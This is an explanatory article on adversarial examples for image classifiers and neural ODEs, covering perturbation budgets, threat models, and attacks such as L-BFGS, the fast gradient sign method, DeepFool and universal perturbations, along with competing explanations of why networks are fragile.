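# Adversarial attacks on neural networks and neural ODEs: how perturbations are crafted and why models are fragile to them

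## Adversarial examples and neural ODEs: the basic ideas

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an attacker changes the colours of a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that used to label the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Researchers described such inputs for spam filters in 2004 and for deep neural networks in 2013, and have since found them in speech recognition, malware detection and text.

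A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a type of network introduced in 2018 that computes its output by solving a differential equation instead of passing the input through a fixed stack of layers. Some researchers expected this continuous form to resist small changes to the input better than ordinary networks do, but others disputed this.

### One loss, two gradients

A classifier is a function f that maps an input x to a list of scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input is also a list of numbers. For example, images in CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with a red, green and blue value for each, so x has 3,072 entries. The function also depends on the network's weights, θ, which are learned during training.

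A loss L measures how badly the scores fit the correct class y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of y. The loss is about 0.11 if the network gives y a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

Training holds the data fixed and moves the weights downhill on this loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ L

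Here η is a small step length and ∇θ L is the gradient, the list of rates at which L changes with each weight. An attack holds the weights fixed and moves the input uphill:

x ← x + η ∇x L

Backpropagation computes the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input, and each takes about the same amount of computation, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it. In a model with score w·x, where w is a single weight and x a single input, the derivative is x with respect to the weight and w with respect to the input. When the input has many entries, an attacker can use the input gradient to find which ones the output depends on most.

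### What counts as an adversarial example

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, give the definition that most of the field uses. For an input x with correct label y, a perturbation δ succeeds if the highest-scoring class of f(x + δ) is not y, and if δ belongs to a set Δ of permitted changes. In most work Δ contains every δ whose size, in some norm, is at most ε. This ε is the perturbation budget. Three ways of measuring size are common:

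- L-infinity: the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|.
- L2: the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0: the number of entries that change at all. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)

For an image with four entries, the perturbation (0.03, −0.01, 0, 0) has an L-infinity size of 0.03, an L2 size of about 0.032, and an L0 size of 2.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) in the L-infinity norm therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by at most eight steps on the original scale. This is the most common setting. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 defended models on the leaderboard: 98 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in a hundred classes) at 8/255, 30 for the larger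 photographs of ImageNet at 4/255, and 20 for CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm with a budget of 0.5.

A robustness figure means little without its norm and its ε, because budgets in different norms don't convert into one another. Under the L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255. That change has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker working under the L2 budget can shift a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

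A small ε is meant to keep the correct answer the same throughout Δ. If an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. The norms only roughly measure whether a change preserves the correct answer, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. A limit on the size of changes fits malware badly, because an attacker can change a malicious program as much as they like provided it still does its damage. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones. They defend the restriction because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against freer ones, and because a precise definition makes claims of robustness falsifiable. That seems right, but a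 model that passes the bounded test may still fail when someone rotates the picture.

The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Some papers instead report the average distance from a test input to its nearest adversarial example, which doesn't require setting a perturbation budget in advance.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

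An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific class the attacker chose beforehand. Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation gives an untargeted attack. Sometimes only one kind of error matters to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless.

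Access matters more than goals for how an attack works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), has published a standard terminology for it. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute ∇x L directly. In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside, and three situations are worth keeping apart:

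- The attacker can submit inputs and read the scores. By comparing the scores of nearby inputs they can estimate the gradient without computing it.
- The attacker can submit inputs but gets only the winning label back. Most small changes to x then produce no visible response at all, and the attacker has to feel out the border between two classes.
- The attacker works on a different model. They train a substitute, craft the perturbation on it with full access, and rely on transfer, the tendency of such perturbations to fool other models too.

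NIST uses "gray-box" for what lies between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

White-box access is often an unrealistic assumption, but researchers make it because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, while the reverse does not hold.

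### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. The set Δ contains too many images to check one by one, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead search Δ for images that the network misclassifies.

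Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90. The reported robust accuracy is then 60%. The attack may have failed on the other 60 images because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search was poor, with a bad step length or too few iterations. A better attack could lower the figure, so 60% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

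Certificates instead give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a given prediction. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such methods, frames the task as finding the smallest margin, over all permitted inputs, between the score of the correct class and that of a rival class. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, the prediction is safe. If a method can prove this for 25 of the 100 images, robust accuracy is at least 25%, and the true value is between 25% and 60%.

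Finding the exact minimum is also intractable for large networks, so most methods compute a lower bound instead. Their proofs are still valid, but they fail to verify some images that are in fact robust. A result of "not verified" can therefore mean either that the image is vulnerable or that the bound was too loose. The gap between the robustness a method can prove and the robustness that attacks suggest can be wide. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared the two on five small networks. One network, trained on perturbed inputs, held up well under attack, but the proof guaranteed far less robustness than the attack results suggested. The only network that did well on both measures was trained specifically to be provable.

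Even a tight robustness certificate applies only to the inputs it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about a thousand test images establishes nothing about the next image a user submits. Later certificates for neural ODEs have the same limit.

### From a residual network to a neural ODE

Many modern image classifiers are residual networks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input:

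x_next = x + f(x)

(From here on f denotes the layers inside a block, not the whole classifier.) Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built on an observation that several groups had already made. The formula is the same as one step of Euler's method, the oldest numerical recipe for solving a differential equation. To follow dx/dt = f(x), Euler's method takes the current rate of change, assumes that it stays constant for a short time h, and moves accordingly:

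x(t + h) = x(t) + h · f(x(t))

With h = 1, this is a residual block. Chen and colleagues asked what happens with more layers and smaller steps. In the limit, the stack of blocks becomes the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t, θ). The input sets the starting value x(0), and the output is x(T), the value at some end time T.

For example, let f(x) = −0.5x, x(0) = 1 and T = 1. The exact solution is x(1) = e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. A single Euler step, equivalent to one residual block, gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ten steps of length 0.1 each multiply x by 0.95, giving 0.95^10, or about 0.599.

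| Euler steps | Step length | Computed x(1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0.1065 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0440 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5987 | 0.0078 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.6058 | 0.0008 |

In a real network, x has thousands of entries and f is a small stack of trained layers. The neural ODE still differs from a residual network in that it uses a single set of weights θ throughout and takes the time t as an extra input, whereas each residual block has its own weights.

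The equation has exactly one solution from each starting point if f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that f can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor (the Lipschitz constant). Chen and colleagues note that finite weights and common activation functions guarantee this. Small perturbations can still grow, however. If the example starts at 1.1 instead of 1, the gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.061 by time 1, but if the sign is changed so that f(x) = +0.5x, the same gap grows to 0.165. Whether a neural ODE damps or amplifies a perturbation depends on the f learned in training.

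Since x keeps the same number of entries throughout, a neural ODE can't by itself turn an image into ten scores. Yan, Du and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019), in which convolutional layers extract features from the image, the ODE block transforms them, and an ordinary final layer produces the scores. They set T = 1 and used Euler steps of 0.1, which is the ten-step scheme above. Such models are competitive on clean data, at least on easy tasks. Chen and colleagues measured a test error of 0.42% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 0.41% for a comparable residual network.

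### Solvers, tolerance and the cost of an input

The solver is the program that steps through the equation. A fixed-step solver, such as the one Yan and colleagues use, takes the same number of steps for every input. An adaptive solver estimates the error of each step. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance that the user sets, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one.

The example shows the mechanism. One crude way to estimate the error is to take a step once in full and once as two halves, and look at the difference. From x = 1, a full step of length 1 gives 0.5 and two half steps give 0.5625, a difference of 0.0625. With a tolerance of 0.01 the solver rejects this. At length 0.5 the difference is 0.0156, still too much. At length 0.25 it is 0.0039 and the solver accepts. If it keeps to that length, it reaches t = 1 after computing f ten times in all, two of them for attempts that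 it threw away. Now start from x = 0.1. The first difference is only 0.00625, so the solver crosses the whole interval in one go with two computations of f. (Practical solvers use cleverer error estimates, but the logic is the same.)

The number of function evaluations, or how many times the solver computes f, is a neural ODE's closest equivalent to depth. Running time grows in proportion to it, and with an adaptive solver it depends on the input. Chen and colleagues found that it rose during training, presumably because the learned equation became more complicated. They also found that they could loosen the tolerance to 0.001 for classification without hurting performance. Rejected steps add significantly to running time. *Hey, that's not an ODE* (2020) reports substantially faster training from a method that only reduces the number of rejected steps.

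### Two ways to get the gradient

Training and white-box attacks both need derivatives of the loss, which are harder to compute in a neural ODE because the loss depends on the output of a numerical solver. The direct approach, which Yan and colleagues used, is to treat the solver's steps as layers and backpropagate through them. This gives the derivative of the calculation the computer actually performed, but it requires storing the state at every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

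Chen and colleagues used the adjoint method, which comes from control theory. Define the adjoint a(t) as the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t. It obeys a differential equation of its own:

da/dt = −a(t) · ∂f/∂x

The value at the end time, a(T), is easy to find because it is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. The solver then runs backwards from T to 0, recomputing x(t) so that it doesn't have to store the intermediate states, and adding up the gradient for the weights. At time 0 it has a(0), the gradient with respect to the block's input. An attacker needs this gradient, and uses ordinary backpropagation through the earlier layers to get from it to the gradient with respect to the pixels.

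In the example, ∂f/∂x is −0.5. If the loss is x(1), then a(1) = 1 and the exact solution gives a(0) = 0.607. Backpropagating through the ten Euler steps gives 0.599. Both values are correct, but the second is the derivative of the ten-step approximation rather than of the exact solution.

It is less clear than it once looked which route is faster. The original version of Chen and colleagues' paper reported that the backward pass needed about half as many function evaluations as the forward pass. In 2026 a team trying to reproduce related work traced that figure to a logging bug, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8. *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024) describes adjoint methods as usually slightly slower, because of the recomputation, and recommends them mainly when memory is limited. It also mentions a third option, reversible solvers, whose steps can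 be undone exactly by algebra. With the ordinary adjoint method, as *MALI* (2021) points out, numerical error makes the path that the solver retraces backwards differ from the forward path, so the gradient is slightly off.

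## 2004 to 2016: the first attacks and the linear explanation

Spammers were deliberately altering inputs well before anyone attacked an image classifier. A basic spam filter is linear, meaning that it scores a message by adding up a weight for each word, positive if the word is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary mail. It blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer can lower the total by adding enough words that are common in ordinary mail. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a learning program could automatically find the best words to add. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed the same weakness in linear filters that year, and in 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek worked out how a spammer could find useful words by sending test messages. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004.

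Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked several widely used classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. The method works on any model that has such a gradient, including neural networks. Decision trees have none, so *Wild Patterns* describes attacking a differentiable substitute instead.

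### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks trained on images, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered pictures. They set out to find the smallest change r that makes the network output a chosen wrong class l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

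Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each of them within the legal range. The condition on the class is awkward, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So they replaced it with a term that changes smoothly:

minimise c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss L is small when the network gives l a high probability, and the constant c sets the price of distortion. If c is very large, the best r is close to zero and the label stays as it was. If c is very small, the optimiser changes the picture as much as it likes. They solved the problem for a series of values of c, looking for the one at which the label only just flips. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works, which must be a slip, since a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*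 restates the search as one for the c that gives the nearest adversarial example.)

The attack used a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their allowed range. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. It would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but a network's loss isn't convex, so the attack may miss the closest adversarial example.

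Even so, for every image they tried on every network, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They got AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning popular in image recognition, to label a random selection of photographs as ostriches, though it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

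### The same errors in other networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others. They tested this on MNIST, measuring distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, at an average distortion of 0.065, fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Both networks classified these training images perfectly before the attack, and still did when random noise of size 0.1 replaced the adversarial perturbation.

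They then split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three networks. Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned from the first half. Network B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layers as A but learned from the second half. The table gives each network's error rate on test images.

| Change to the test images | Distortion | A | B | C |
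|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial for A, smallest possible | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

At their smallest size, few of the perturbations also fooled C. The attack stops as soon as it crosses A's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary in C is enough to keep the label correct. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations without changing their direction, perturbations made for one network raised the error rate of another, trained on entirely different images, to between 22% and 50%. The direction therefore depends considerably on the task and the data, not just on the randomness of one training run.

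### Stretching, and the pockets hypothesis

The researchers also looked for the source of the instability in the weights. If layer k has the Lipschitz constant L_k, the whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the product of these constants:

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K · ‖r‖

Here φ(x) is the network's output. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The last two operations never push two points further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for AlexNet's eight layers, whose product is about 790,000.

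A perturbation could grow this much only if it matched the direction that each layer amplifies most, and there may be no such perturbation. A large bound therefore does not prove that a network is fragile, as the researchers stressed, but a small one would guarantee that small perturbations have small effects. They suggested penalising the bounds during training.

The bounds did not explain why a network that does well on new test images should fail on images so close to them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets of the input space so rare that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that labels numbers as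 positive or negative and gets all of them right except the rational numbers. A number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier gets a perfect test score, but every test point has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, which the classifier gets wrong.

As Tanay and Griffin point out, this picture doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The experiments with networks A, B and C are also hard to reconcile with it. If the errors were isolated specks, a network trained on other images should have its specks in other places. Nonlinearity also can't explain the fragility of a linear classifier with no hidden layers, for which Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples at an average distortion of 0.062. The average distortions for their networks with hidden layers were similar, at 0.058 and 0.065.

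### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are fragile because they are too linear. For example, a linear model that separates cats from dogs in CIFAR-10-sized pictures might have 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Its score is w·x + b, where b is a constant, and a positive score means "cat". One photograph of a cat gets a score of 0.9, which is called its margin.

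The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 8/255, and wants to lower the score as far as possible. Each input contributes separately to the sum, so the best choice is to lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε:

η = −ε · sign(w)

Each input then moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so together they lower the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. The score falls from 0.9 to −0.06, and the model outputs "dog".

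Now suppose the attacker moves every input by 8/255 but picks each direction by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel, so the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. It comes to 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The margin is about fifty times larger, so random noise of this size is unlikely to change the label. This matches what Szegedy and colleagues found when they tested random noise.

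In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the perturbation's L-infinity size stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and said this surprises us because we have poor intuition for spaces with more than three dimensions.

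### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers have made deep networks, though nonlinear, behave much like linear models. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Engineers like these units because nearly linear functions are easy to train. Older networks with S-shaped units work best when the units stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

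If the network is close to linear around x, the loss is too:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η · ∇x L

The gradient now does the job that w did in the cat example. Among all perturbations within the L-infinity budget, the one that raises this approximation the most moves every input by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

η = ε · sign(∇x L)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backpropagation, against the many that L-BFGS needs, and for a linear two-class model it is exactly the worst perturbation in the budget. It discards the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits each input separately, so there is nothing to gain from moving a less important one by less than ε. (Attacks that repeat the step came later.)

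On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is much larger than 8/255, but MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and people can still read the perturbed digits. On ImageNet photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

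Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their linear explanation. That success is good evidence that the loss keeps rising along the gradient, but this is a weaker claim than full linearity.

### Evidence against isolated pockets

A more direct test is to move along the perturbation's direction and track the class scores. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε on an MNIST digit, each class's score was piecewise linear in ε, with only a few pieces, and once the label became wrong it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. So adversarial examples fill broad regions. If they were isolated points, the label would have switched back and forth as ε changed. Any perturbation that points roughly along the gradient and is long enough will reach one of these regions. This also helps explain transfer, since two networks need only have similar gradients to make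 the same mistakes.

Networks that misclassify the same adversarial example often assign it the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and showed them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre. Among the images that each model and the maxout network both misclassified, the linear classifier chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%.

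The gap is in the direction the linear explanation predicts. But with nine wrong classes to choose from, 54.3% agreement is also far above chance, even though the RBF network is supposed to be nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network also has a strong linear component, because it agreed with the linear classifier at a similar rate. They may be right, but that makes the test less able to distinguish their hypothesis from other explanations for why models share mistakes. They acknowledged that linearity did not explain all of the shared errors.

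Their other experiments showed that some simple defences barely helped. When they averaged twelve networks with different random starting points, an attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack on just one member still fooled the group 87.9% of the time. Training on images with random noise left error rates of 86% to 90% because, as in the cat example, random noise hardly ever contains the aligned direction. The RBF network had an error rate of 55.4% under attack, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF networks don't generalise well, and attempts to train deeper ones failed. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a trade-off between making networks linear enough to train easily and nonlinear enough to resist attacks.

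### DeepFool: the distance to the nearest boundary

The fast gradient sign method always perturbs an image by the maximum amount allowed, even if a tenth of that would change the label. A more useful measure of a network's fragility is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes.

In a linear two-class model, the boundary is the set of points with a score of zero, and the shortest path to it runs along w. The L2 length of this path is the margin divided by the length of w. In the cat example, w has length 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.554, so the distance is 0.9/0.554 = 1.62. The full sign perturbation had a length of 1.74, so it overshot the boundary slightly. A perturbation in a random direction would have to be about 90 long to have the same effect, which is more than the distance of 55 between an all-black and an all-white picture.

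Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the formula to deep networks by applying it repeatedly. Their attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, computes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, takes the step, and starts again from the new point. For a network with score f the step is

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

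Suppose a curved model has the same score and gradient at our photograph as the linear one. The first step is again 1.62 long, but because of the curvature, the score there is 0.1 instead of zero. If the gradient at the new point has length 0.5, the next step is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 long. DeepFool stops when the label changes, and lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with every rival class at each step and moves toward the closest one.

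Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the two older attacks. The table shows the average L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image, and the time per image in brackets. (The ImageNet times come from a graphics processor, the others from a laptop.)

| Network and data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
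| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | no figure |

The comparison is a little unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which is designed for the L-infinity norm and was run with a single ε large enough to fool 90% of the images. When size was measured in L-infinity instead, a version of DeepFool for that norm produced perturbations about two to three times smaller than the fast gradient sign method's, rather than five or more times smaller. DeepFool's advantage over L-BFGS is mostly speed.

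DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. That fits the linear explanation quite well, because a strongly curved function would have required many corrections. But on some datasets, the fast gradient sign method couldn't fool the network on every image, however large ε was. That would be odd if the gradient at the original image remained reliable for large perturbations.

DeepFool takes the locally best step each time and may miss the nearest boundary, so its distances are still upper bounds on the true distance. Tighter upper bounds can change a conclusion. When the researchers retrained a network on fast gradient sign images and measured the effect with both attacks, the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the gain in robustness and did not show that the network had become less robust after the first round.

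### One perturbation for almost every image

In a linear two-class model, the same perturbation works on many pictures. Subtracting ε · sign(w) lowers the score of every cat photograph by 0.96 and changes the label of those with a margin below 0.96. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single small vector v could also change a deep network's labels for most natural images.

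Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next one. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from x + v to find the shortest extra push over the boundary, adds that push to v, and shrinks the result to fit the budget if it exceeds it. It keeps going through the set until v fools the desired share of the images.

They used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and an L-infinity budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. On 50,000 unseen images, the resulting vectors changed the label for 93.7% with VGG-F, an eight-layer network, and for 84.0% with ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers. The lowest rate among the six networks was 77.8%. For GoogLeNet, a vector computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on over 30% of unseen images. The vectors also fooled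 networks they weren't made for, but less often. The one made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on at least 53% of images, while the rate for some other pairs was about 40%.

A universal perturbation has to be longer than one made for a single image. For CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the universal perturbation had an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. DeepFool's tailored perturbations for the same network had averaged 0.27% of the image's length. The universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, but random vectors of the same length did so on only 10%.

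To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest perturbation from each of many images to the decision boundary. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows the boundary's orientation there. In a linear two-class model, all these perturbations lie along one line. If the boundary had a different orientation near each image, they would spread evenly over all dimensions. CaffeNet was between these two cases, with most of the perturbations lying close to a subspace of few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 most important dimensions fooled the network on 38% of new images, nearly four times the rate for ordinary random vectors.

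This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, and it agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that the direction matters more than the exact point. However, it doesn't show that the network is linear. The researchers found several nearly perpendicular universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, so there are many bad directions. Retraining did not remove them. Five extra rounds of training on perturbed images lowered the fooling rate for VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%, but the rate rose to 80.0% when the researchers repeated the procedure on the retrained network.

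### Boundary tilting: linear models need not be fragile

Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear models can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity and high dimension are enough to produce them. They first argued that having more inputs doesn't help the attacker, because the score grows along with the shift the attacker can cause. If the cat photograph has four times as many pixels and the weights keep their size, the aligned perturbation lowers the score by 3.86 instead of 0.96, but the margin also rises from 0.9 to 3.6 because four times as many pixels contribute to it.

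They checked this by training one linear classifier to tell threes from sevens in MNIST at the original 28 × 28 pixels and another at 200 × 200, which has more than fifty times as many inputs. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of roughly 0.16 per pixel, so the change was equally visible at both sizes.

They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. It sorts 100 × 100 pixel pictures whose left half is random noise and whose right half is either black or white. Training on 5,000 pictures per class produced weights near zero on the left and almost equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and has to turn black into white to reach the other class with equal confidence, by which point the new label is correct.

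Both models are linear and have thousands of inputs, but they differ in how far their inputs are from the boundary. In the L-infinity norm, the distance to a linear boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is 0.9/30.72, or about 7.5/255, for the cat and about one half for the black and white pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues' account shows how to compute this distance, but doesn't explain why training should make it small.

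Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real pictures occupy only a thin sheet of the space of all possible pictures. The training data fix where the boundary crosses the sheet but hardly restrict its angle, so the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. Suppose that every cat and dog photograph has an identical grey border, which adds 3,072 inputs that never vary. The model can give these inputs weights of 0.1 and adjust the constant b so that every real photograph keeps the same score. But the length of the weight vector rises from 0.554 to 5.57, and the shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary falls from 1.62 to 0.16. Accuracy on clean pictures does not reveal this, because none of them has an altered border.

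Few directions in real data have no variance at all, but a boundary can also tilt along a direction of low variance with little effect on the labels. Tanay and Griffin measured this tilt as the angle between the model's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In one of their calculations, the data's standard deviation was a thousand times smaller in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2% of the labels.

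Overfitting can cause such a tilt. When they replaced 5% of the black and white pictures with noise, a classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights (regularisation) did not fit the noise pictures and tilted by about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, it fitted every noise picture, tilted by 87 degrees, and became vulnerable to barely visible perturbations that looked like static, much like those for GoogLeNet. On the threes and sevens, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and test accuracy was highest at a tilt between the two.

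Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem. Their only evidence is a resemblance between the perturbations, and their results show that better regularisation does not always solve the problem. When they rescaled the inputs before training, as is common practice, even a well-chosen penalty left tilts of 85 degrees or more at test error rates of 1.2% and 1.5%. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain transfer, because a network that has fitted the quirks of its own training images has no obvious reason to share its errors with one trained on different images.

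The linear account still describes how small changes add up along a common direction, and it still provides a recipe for attacks, but its claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for fragility no longer holds. A later experiment also weakened the assumption that networks are linear near each input. A network of rectified linear units consists of exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its fast gradient sign version crosses many of them, typically more than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore not a single linear piece around each image, although it can still be close to linear there if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

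## 2016 to 2018: attacks by repeated optimisation, and training against them

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient only once, which is enough against a linear two-class model. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to increasing the loss once the pixels have changed.

### Why a single step often misses

Take just two pixels, and let u and v be the changes to them as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss rises by

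u + 0.2v − uv

At the original image, the slope of the loss is 1 for u and 0.2 for v. Both slopes are positive, so the fast gradient sign method raises both pixels by the full budget, which increases the loss by 0.2. But the slope for v is 0.2 − u, which turns negative once u passes 0.2. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second by the full budget would have increased the loss by 1.8.

An attacker who moves a quarter of the budget at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move finds this better answer. The first step leads to (0.25, 0.25), where the slope for v is already −0.05, so the attacker starts decreasing v and reaches (1, −1) after six steps in total.

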